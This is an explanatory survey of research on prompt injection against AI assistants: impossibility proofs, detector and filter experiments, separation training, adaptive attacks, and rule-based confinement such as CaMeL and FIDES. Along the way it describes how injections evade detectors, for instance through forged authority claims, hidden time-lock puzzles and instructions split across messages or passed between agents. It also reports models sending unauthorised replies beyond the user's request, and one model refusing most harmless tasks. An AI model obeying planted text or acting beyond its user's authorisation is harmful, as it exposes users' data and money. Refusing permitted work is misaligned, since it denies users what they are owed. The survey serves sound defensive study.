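Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that a standard model cannot separate instructions from data. They start from the embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents each token. A standard model uses one table of embeddings for all tokens, so the word "send" starts out the same in Ana's request and in a stranger's email.

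They ask for a property they call semantic-faithful control. Decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory may depend on what outside text means, but not on how its author worded or encoded it. Their argument that training cannot guarantee this has four steps:

1. Outside text enters the same internal computation that produces those decisions.
2. Trusted and untrusted text have overlapping internal representations, so no classifier working from the representations alone can always tell which is which.
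3. An author can express the same content in endlessly many ways, but training covers only finitely many of them.
4. Correct behaviour on the versions in training therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The second step has an exact form. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is

$$P_e^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues show that the distributions overlap in the initial embeddings, but they only assume that the overlap persists in the deeper layers, where the model forms its decisions. Their measurements on one 8-billion-parameter model are consistent with this assumption but do not establish it.

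The last step of their proof does not follow. They conclude that the model's behaviour on an unseen wording is wrong because training does not certify it, but a model could handle every unseen wording correctly without anyone being able to prove it. The argument supports only the narrower claim that training on examples cannot by itself guarantee safety, and it gives no failure rate. In their own small test, two mid-sized models refused all five attacks, although the injected text changed the wording of the models' answers.

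Pant and colleagues list designs to which the theorem does not apply, including separate processing of trusted and untrusted text, fixed barriers between the two inside the model, and outside software that decides on tool calls and memory writes. Even a design that achieved semantic-faithful control would remain open to the forged refund approval, because the property allows the meaning of a message to affect decisions, and a lie in plain English deceives through its meaning.

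### Filters weaker than the model

A company might instead place a separate program, one that uses less compute than the model, in front of it to catch malicious messages. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work. They study prompts that elicit harmful answers, a broader problem than injection by email, but in both cases the filter must catch malicious text before it reaches the model.

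The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to create but can only be opened with a long computation. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choice of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle or tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

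The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers widely believe.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model and cannot inspect its internals in use.
- Innocent prompts vary enough for an attacker to hide a message in them.
- The model behaves in the required way, recovering and obeying hidden instructions.

Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The result shows that no filtering method works for every possible model, but it does not show how often a filter would miss an attack on the model in Ana's assistant.

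The assumption about speed is more realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and its owner would have to ask whether the filter itself could be trusted. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for much stronger filters, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public cryptographic key.

Checking the model's output does not always help. Researchers have constructed cases in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful output from safe output, even if the filter runs longer than the model. But they also note that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Software can enforce a €50 limit on payments without detecting hidden messages, though the limit would also block a legitimate €300 refund.

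*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about programs that rewrite prompts. If such a program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every prompt safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space and shows that the program must leave some point on the edge of the safe region unchanged. The theorem does not cover output checks, human review, or filters that reject messages instead of rewriting them.

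### A context-blind rule that comes with a guarantee

Proofs can also support rules that ignore the content of messages. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, starts from noninterference, a strict standard under which nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. A calendar assistant violates this standard in its normal work, because it answers meeting requests with the user's free times.

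Dongol therefore compares the assistant with a hypothetical reference version. Both follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text, and the same outside software checks their tool calls, but the model in the reference version never obeys incoming text. The real assistant is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn more than they could from the reference version. For example, an injected order to send the calendar isn't a leak if an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same calendar, but an injected order to include a password-reset code is, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

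Under this standard, Dongol proves that no injection can cause an additional leak if the outside software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the assistant first reads untrusted text. This result, which he calls the fence theorem, holds whichever instructions the model obeys. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

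If the software withdraws the tools only after the assistant has read the email, an injection in the email can make the assistant use them before they are withdrawn.

An assistant that only summarises mail loses nothing under this rule. But with the fence around her mail and calendar tools, Ana's assistant could not move the appointment or reply after reading the dentist's email. Dongol's standard does not count that loss, because the reference version loses the same tools, and even a monitor that blocked every action would meet the standard. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it does not protect against a forged refund, which can cost the company money without revealing any information.

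User approval can restore the assistant's ability to reply, but its safety depends on whether the user approves the exact text. If Ana approves one outgoing email without fixing its contents, an injection can use that approval to send her private data. If she approves the exact text, the software will send only that text, but an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text. Ana also still has to decide whether the email she is answering really came from her dentist.

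## Experiments on filters and on training models to ignore instructions in data

Removing an assistant's tools stops an injection but also prevents the assistant from doing its work. Developers who want to keep the tools usually score each message for signs of an attack, delete suspicious passages, or train the model to ignore instructions that arrive as data. These defences examine what a message says but take little or no account of who sent it and what the user authorised. In tests, they stop most attacks of the kinds their designers anticipated, but they do much worse against attackers who adapt and against false claims in ordinary business prose.

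### How the defences work

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores how much a piece of text resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the text or stops the assistant. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. Developers usually train the detector on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks, so it learns the wording that past attackers used.

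*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on AgentDojo, a common test that plants attacks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With no defence, the assistant completed 73% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 22% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard cut successful attacks to 13%, but completed tasks fell to 40%. PIGuard cut successful attacks to 6 to 8% and kept completed tasks at 71%. But on a separate web-browsing test, PIGuard reduced completed tasks from 99% to 8%.

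A filter edits the text instead of rejecting it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model that receives the user's request and the incoming text, and returns the text without the injected parts. It needs the request because some commands in data are harmless, such as the items in an email titled "TODOs for the week". DataFilter therefore uses a little context, but it is not designed to establish who wrote the text. Across several benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2% and reduced usefulness by about 1%. The tests did not include attacks optimised by computer against the model.

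The third approach changes the model itself. OpenAI's training to rank system, developer, user and tool messages is one version. StruQ, an academic method, puts untrusted text in its own type of message and trains the model to follow instructions only from the other types. *SecAlign* (2024) goes further by showing the model a good and a bad answer to the same input. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Training minimises

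$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\bigr)$$

The term $r(y)$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ divided by the probability that the original model gives it for the same input. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ scales the comparison. The quantity shrinks as the model favours the recipe over the yoga answer more strongly than the original model did.

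Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request. Chen and colleagues fixed this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and by using the original model's answers as training examples. The new version, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was almost as useful as the original model, and the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The same method worked on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

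### Measuring whether a model separates instructions from data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tests this separation without involving an attacker. Each test item contains a task, some data and a "probe", which is an unrelated instruction with a one-word answer. In one item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The researchers run the model once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model has answered the probe.

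Let $w$ be the one-word answer, $y^I$ the model's output when the probe is in the instructions, and $y^D$ its output when the probe is in the data. The separation score is

$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{number of items with } w \in y^I \text{ and } w \notin y^D}{\text{number of items with } w \in y^I}$$

A model scores 100% if it follows probes in its instructions and ignores those in its data. Nine models tested on 9,160 items scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, which means that of the probes it could answer when they were in its instructions, it also followed about four out of five when they were in the data. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller ones.

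Stating in the prompt which part to obey raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped generate the test items, which may have given it an advantage. Further training raised the average score of seven openly available models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But when the probe was a real instruction, they answered only 50.0% correctly, down from 67.8% before the training. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a different architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the separation between instructions and data into the architecture and evaluates it with the same score.

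A model can score poorly and still be hard to attack. When Chen and colleagues planted instructions in the same test items, GPT-5 followed 52.6% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%. On AgentDojo, where the planted instructions were harmful, the same models followed only 0.2% and 2.3%. Both models are now out of date, but the gap suggests that they resisted harmful instructions without reliably separating instructions from data. The score also counts following any instruction in the data as a failure, so it does not measure whether a coding assistant follows a README file when its user wants it to.

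### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested detectors and separation training on messages made dangerous by a claim they contain. They used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in only one clause. In one version, the clause asserts that the assistant already has authority to reply, for instance because company policy has pre-approved it. In the other, it makes a neutral remark, for instance that an automatic reply would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant, so a detector can't use that word to distinguish them, and neither uses the stock phrases of injection attacks.

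They first gave all 8,400 emails to two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two versions. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen email claiming authority gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43, so it scored the neutral email higher slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

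A detector trained on claims of authority would probably do better, since such claims have recognisable wording. It still could not tell a true claim from a false one with the same wording, by the trade-off theorem.

The second part of the experiment varied the user's request. In the restrictive version, the user asked only for a summary or a similar reading task, so the assistant should never have sent an email. In the permissive version, the user asked for replies, so it should always have sent one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign-70B, the version trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

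| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claims authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, email claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The training made the unauthorised replies much more common. The false claim of authority made little difference, raising their rate by 4.2 percentage points for the original model and 3.1 for the trained one. With either email, both models failed mostly by going beyond the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist familiar forms of injection, or that the training assumed a simpler setting in which nothing outside the request could justify an action.

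They also tested whether the models would warn the user. They took 4,300 injections written for a public hacking contest, placed them in ordinary emails, and told the models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any email. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6%, about 1,500 fewer.

The training method may explain this. The answer it treats as "good" is the one the original model gives when the injection is absent, so that answer never mentions an injection. A model trained this way can still handle commands in text. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of sentences containing commands, Meta-SecAlign-70B gave a correct one 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

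The experiment used synthetic emails, and its results cover only two detectors and one trained model. The system prompt also encouraged sending replies. It instructed the assistant to act without asking whenever a reply was appropriate, and it listed "common communication norms" among the things that could make one appropriate. A polite acknowledgement might satisfy that rule even when the user had asked only for a summary, so some of the replies counted as failures are debatable. But the original model had the same prompt, so the prompt does not explain why the trained model sent so many more replies.

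Stronger models may also handle these emails better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of 150 sampled scenarios, before any attacker revised the emails. The experiment therefore shows that separation training can make a model worse at respecting what its user authorised, but not that it usually does.

### Attackers who adapt

Most papers that propose a defence report results against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence, see what fails and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers, and the rest target injections.

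Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate messages, try them on the defended model, score the results and use the best messages to write new candidates. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates, and in another, reinforcement learning also updates the model that writes them. The researchers did not tightly limit the computing power available for attacks, and against detectors they let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

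| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% each |
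| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The rates in the table are the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually found a message that worked, not the share of malicious emails that get through. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so they warn against ranking them by these figures.

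Many of the successful messages contained no obvious attempt to override the user. Some presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, and others cited an invented company policy. Nasr and colleagues observe that a detector could not flag such messages, especially out of context, without also flagging many more harmless ones.

### Tracing an action to the text that caused it

Some newer defences wait until the assistant proposes an action and then look for the text that prompted it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this by removing one piece of the input at a time. For an action $Y$, an input $C$ and a piece $X$ of that input, they define the influence of $X$ as

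$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the input without $X$. A large value means that the assistant would have been much less likely to take the action without that piece. CausalArmor makes this check before actions such as sending or writing. In its default setting, if some piece of untrusted text has more influence than the user's request, a second language model removes the suspected instructions from that text. The software also deletes the assistant's reasoning since it read the text, and the assistant decides again.

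Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor in a simulated online shop, where an attacker followed the conversation and planted matching instructions in the product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant, CausalArmor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%, though the assistant took 38% longer. PIGuard stopped nearly as many attacks, but task completion fell to 55.1%. An attacker who searched for a way around CausalArmor itself would be a stronger threat than this one, who adapted only to the conversation.

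CausalArmor has difficulty with data-dependent tasks. Suppose Ana's assistant moves her appointment with probability 0.8 after reading the dentist's email. Without the email the probability would be 0.01, and without her request to keep the calendar up to date it would be 0.2. With these invented numbers, the email's influence is $\ln(0.8/0.01) \approx 4.4$ and her request's is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. CausalArmor would flag the genuine email, which has more influence because only it contains the new time.

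The second model would then have to select what to remove. It is given Ana's request and a description of the calendar tool, so it may well keep the new time as a fact and delete only real commands. But the same information would support keeping the new time in a forged email. Measuring influence shows which text caused the action, and in Ana's case the genuine email and the forged one cause it equally.

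### Combining defences

If each defence misses different attacks, using several together should stop more attacks. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 arrangements of 13 defences, including each defence alone and an assistant with no defence. The main tests used AgentDojo and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Arrangement | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded |
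|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Markers around outside text, plus a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Four defences, including two that clean incoming text | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The four-defence arrangement completed two of 40 tasks. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures to interactions between defences that each worked on their own. For example, one defence added marker characters to untrusted text, including a file number. The assistant then asked for a file with the altered number, which did not exist. In other arrangements, a program that paraphrased text changed a message the user wanted sent word for word.

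Better engineering can recover some of this loss. Keeping a record of where the cleaned text came from raised the share of tasks the four-defence arrangement completed from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. A coding agent that followed rules drawn from such repairs got six other arrangements to complete every legitimate task in its tests.

Attacks designed for a specific arrangement of defences succeeded in 8% of runs against both the two-defence and the four-defence versions. The four-defence version therefore gave no extra protection against these attacks, although it made the assistant nearly useless. The 8% rate is far below those that Nasr and colleagues reached, but these attackers had much less opportunity to revise their attacks. A separate automated search, limited to five attempts per task, found a way past each of the three arrangements it was tested on. The messages it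 found often looked like ordinary task data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link.

Much of the successful pair's strength also comes from the limit on tools, which does not depend on recognising an attack. Pairs that only modified or filtered text let through 7.1% of fixed attacks on average, while pairs that also restricted or checked actions let through 1.7%.

### Attacks spread over several messages

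A defence that checks messages one at a time can also miss an attack whose parts are harmless on their own. Suppose Ana's assistant receives an email giving a new address for her dentist's office, and a week later receives another asking patients to send the office their updated insurance details. Both are common kinds of message. If the new address is false, the assistant may send Ana's details to a stranger, although neither email asks it to do that.

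To stop this, a detector that scores each email separately would have to give at least one of them a high score. It would then give similar scores to legitimate notices about new addresses or insurance. Changing the threshold does not help, because the danger comes from the combination of emails.

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested whether assistants would act on an instruction split across separate pieces of retrieved text. They used simulated email, GitHub and Slack accounts and let an automated attacker revise the pieces over repeated runs. When the pieces arrived in separate tool results, the attack's average success rate across seven models was 40.7% or 47.6%, depending on how much other text surrounded them. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.6-Luna and as high as 96.3% for Ministral-3-14B, a small model. The experiment shows that many models will assemble the pieces,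 but it doesn't measure how often a good detector would miss them, because Lee and colleagues left stronger defences for future work.

A developer could have the detector read all the messages together, but many detectors get worse as the text gets longer. In a test by Wang, Zou and colleagues on summarising long government reports, 86% of simple injections succeeded without a defence. PIGuard lowered the rate to 80%, and PromptGuard left it at 86%. The researchers' own defence, *AgentWatcher*, reduced it to 6%. It picks out the passages the model attended to most when choosing its action, and a second model then compares them with written rules and the user's task.

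Removing one message at a time, as CausalArmor does, has a different weakness. If either of two planted messages would be enough to cause an action, removing one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to have much influence. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers might therefore spread their influence over several passages. Meta-SecAlign's developers say they have not tested it against instructions in several messages that reinforce one another.

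### The case for using them anyway

Defenders can reply that few attackers have the resources of a research team. One standard optimisation method needs 256,000 queries to the model (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string. Someone sending the same crude injection to thousands of inboxes will not do that for each one, and a filter that reduces the success rate from 40% to 2% stops 95% of the attacks that would have worked. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

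These defences are also fairly easy to adopt. DataFilter works in front of any model, including commercial ones whose internals are secret. Separation training adds no extra computation when the model runs. On one benchmark, even an optimised attack succeeded less often against Meta-SecAlign-70B than against the original model (47.1% versus 98.1%).

The extra effort required of an attacker protects Ana less if the attacker can practise. A stranger who emails her cannot see her detector's scores, but may be able to buy the same assistant and test messages on it. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to other customers too. This testing is worth the effort if the assistant pays refunds, but probably not if it only sorts newsletters.

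The developers of these methods do not present them as complete protection. *SecAlign* describes its method as unsuitable for use on its own. Kim and colleagues recommend combining CausalArmor with two other measures, giving tools as few permissions as possible and asking the user to confirm high-risk actions.

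## Experiments on assistants confined by rules outside the model

Filters and separation training fail when a model misreads an attacker's text. Other defences use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. The software checks which action the assistant proposes and where the data came from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the rules are right and the software applies them to every action, the protection holds for any wording of the attack.

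Rules outside the model offer the strongest case for making a general assistant safe without understanding each message. In tests, some systems confined this way have stopped every attack that would have broken their rules. They also complete fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant, and in many of the tasks they can no longer complete, the next step depends on a message's content.

### Two models and a controller

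In his 2023 post on the dual-model pattern, Willison divides the assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads what strangers write. A quarantined model reads strangers' text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, carries data between them. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, the assistant works like this:

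1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Ana.

The privileged model works with the two names and never receives the text behind them. If the email contains an instruction to delete all of Ana's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. As an exception, Willison allows the quarantined model to pass back a category from a fixed list once the controller has checked that the answer is on the list, because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into such an answer.

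The design guarantees that a stranger's text cannot choose which tools the assistant uses, but the summary could still be false, and a malicious one could persuade Ana to paste private data into a website. She might also copy a stranger's text into her own request, which the privileged model trusts. Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

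### Six design patterns

The six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published in June 2025 include Willison's and five others.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
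| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make that one answer wrong |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the text behind the name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text, such as the user's request, from the context window once the model has used it | Affect the steps before the deletion |

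Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send all of this month's invoices to the accounts department. Under the map-reduce pattern, an attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice but cannot make the assistant send any other file. The injection therefore achieves no more than submitting a fake invoice would, and the accounts department still has to catch the fake.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the structure of the patterns to argue for them, and illustrate them with case studies. Measurements are available only for particular systems.

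### CaMeL: a program written before the mail arrives

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows the code-then-execute pattern. Its privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

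In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the assistant's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Incoming data can select a branch already in the plan but cannot add one. The policies provide a second layer of protection. For example, they can stop the program from emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

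For Ana's request to keep her calendar up to date, the planner might write this (simplified) program:

```
for email in get_new_mail():
    change = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Does this email move an appointment? Which one, and to when?", email)
    if change.moved:
        move_event(change.appointment, change.new_time)
```

The dentist's email then passes through the system as follows:

1. The planner has already finished. It had Ana's request and the tool descriptions, and it never receives the email.
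2. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts three values: yes, an appointment has moved; it is the dentist's; the new time is Thursday at three.
3. The interpreter labels all three values as coming from the body of that email. Anything the program computes from them keeps the label.
4. The program reaches the command `move_event`, and the interpreter compares the labels with the policy for calendar changes.

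The program has no command for sending mail, so neither the dentist nor an impostor can get a reply, whatever they write. If Ana had asked only for a summary, the program would have no calendar command either, and no email could move her appointment. In the experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described earlier, models often replied to emails when the user had asked only for a summary. A plan without a send command would have prevented those replies.

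CaMeL does this by using one part of the context, Ana's request, to fix the plan before any message can affect it. The policy determines whether the appointment moves.

| Policy for calendar changes | Email from the dentist | Email from an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Appointment moves | Appointment moves |
| Accept only times that Ana supplied | Blocked until Ana approves | Blocked until Ana approves |
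| Also accept times in email from the dentist's confirmed address | Appointment moves | Blocked until Ana approves |

The third policy gives the best results, but someone has to supply the address and decide that the dentist's office may move appointments. It also fails if the impostor has taken over the office's account.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results that CaMeL's developers reported on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended assistant.

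In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent passes work to several specialised ones. They set no security policies, so their tests measured only control-flow integrity. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

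Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted to teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model. CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But the attacks were fixed, and the newest models resisted nearly all of them without CaMeL. Only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's limited attacks. For these models, CaMeL's benefit would have to come from stopping newer attacks. The benchmark is also a doubtful measure of usefulness for Fable 5, which refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when no attack was present.

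Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction. The coordinating agent puts the resulting summary into its message to a third agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to an outsider. The system leaks the data even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules.

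Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps external data out of the instructions. After this change, no attack succeeded. The change lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner decide step by step and restricts the planner according to what it has read.

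FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the assistant uses data $x$ and $y$ to produce $z$, the label of $z$ is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. If $x$ or $y$ is untrusted, so is $z$, and only people who may read both $x$ and $y$ may read $z$. For example, if one email is for Ana and her dentist and another is for Ana and her employer, only Ana may read a summary of the two.

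Software checks the labels before each tool call, using two basic rules. A consequential action, such as moving an appointment, must come from trusted data. Information may go only to people allowed to read it. The second rule limits the damage even if the assistant is fooled, because the attacker still cannot receive data they aren't allowed to read.

Without further measures, the first email the planner read would make everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with names, as Willison proposed. The planner may read the replaced text, but its context window then becomes untrusted and the planner can no longer take consequential actions.

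Costa and colleagues illustrate an intermediate approach with a task much like Ana's. A user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planner reads only that output. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden value, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

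Strictly, the answer is untrusted too, so this needs a looser rule that accepts a yes or no from untrusted text and lets unread details into the calendar. The attacker then controls a single bit of the planner's decision. That bit can't carry an instruction such as "forward the mailbox", but a yes is enough to create a false meeting or move Ana's appointment.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that private data cannot flow directly to places where the policy forbids it. The proof does not cover indirect leaks. Someone who can observe which tools the assistant uses may still learn something about the private data, because the choice of tool can depend on it.

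On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic assistant and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and did not consider them real violations. The cases they excluded across their tests included actions the software had blocked, messages the rules allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text, though the changed wording could still mislead a reader.

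How much the rules reduced task completion depended on the type of work. The table shows completion rates without attacks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final response would work whatever the data contained. Summarising emails and sending the summary to a colleague isn't data-dependent, because the steps are always the same.

| Type of work | Data-dependent tasks | Completed by basic assistant, no rules | Completed by FIDES with rules |
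|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The losses were largest in banking and messaging, where incoming data most often determines the next step. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Much of the loss in travel, however, came from GPT-4o's trouble working with hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model can therefore recover tasks that a weaker one handled badly, but not tasks that the rules forbid.

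### Conseca: a new policy for each request

A fixed set of rules has to suit every request. Conseca, a prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), instead has a language model write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and whatever information the developer considers safe, such as email addresses and file names. It lists which tool calls the assistant may make and which values it may use in them. It also gives a reason for each rule, and a person can check these reasons. Ordinary software then compares every proposed action with the policy.

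In one example, a user named Alice asks the assistant to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It does not let the assistant delete anything.

Conseca blocks every tool call outside the current policy if the developer has connected it correctly, but the policy itself may be wrong. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested it on 20 tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials.

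| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed and permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed and restrictive: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
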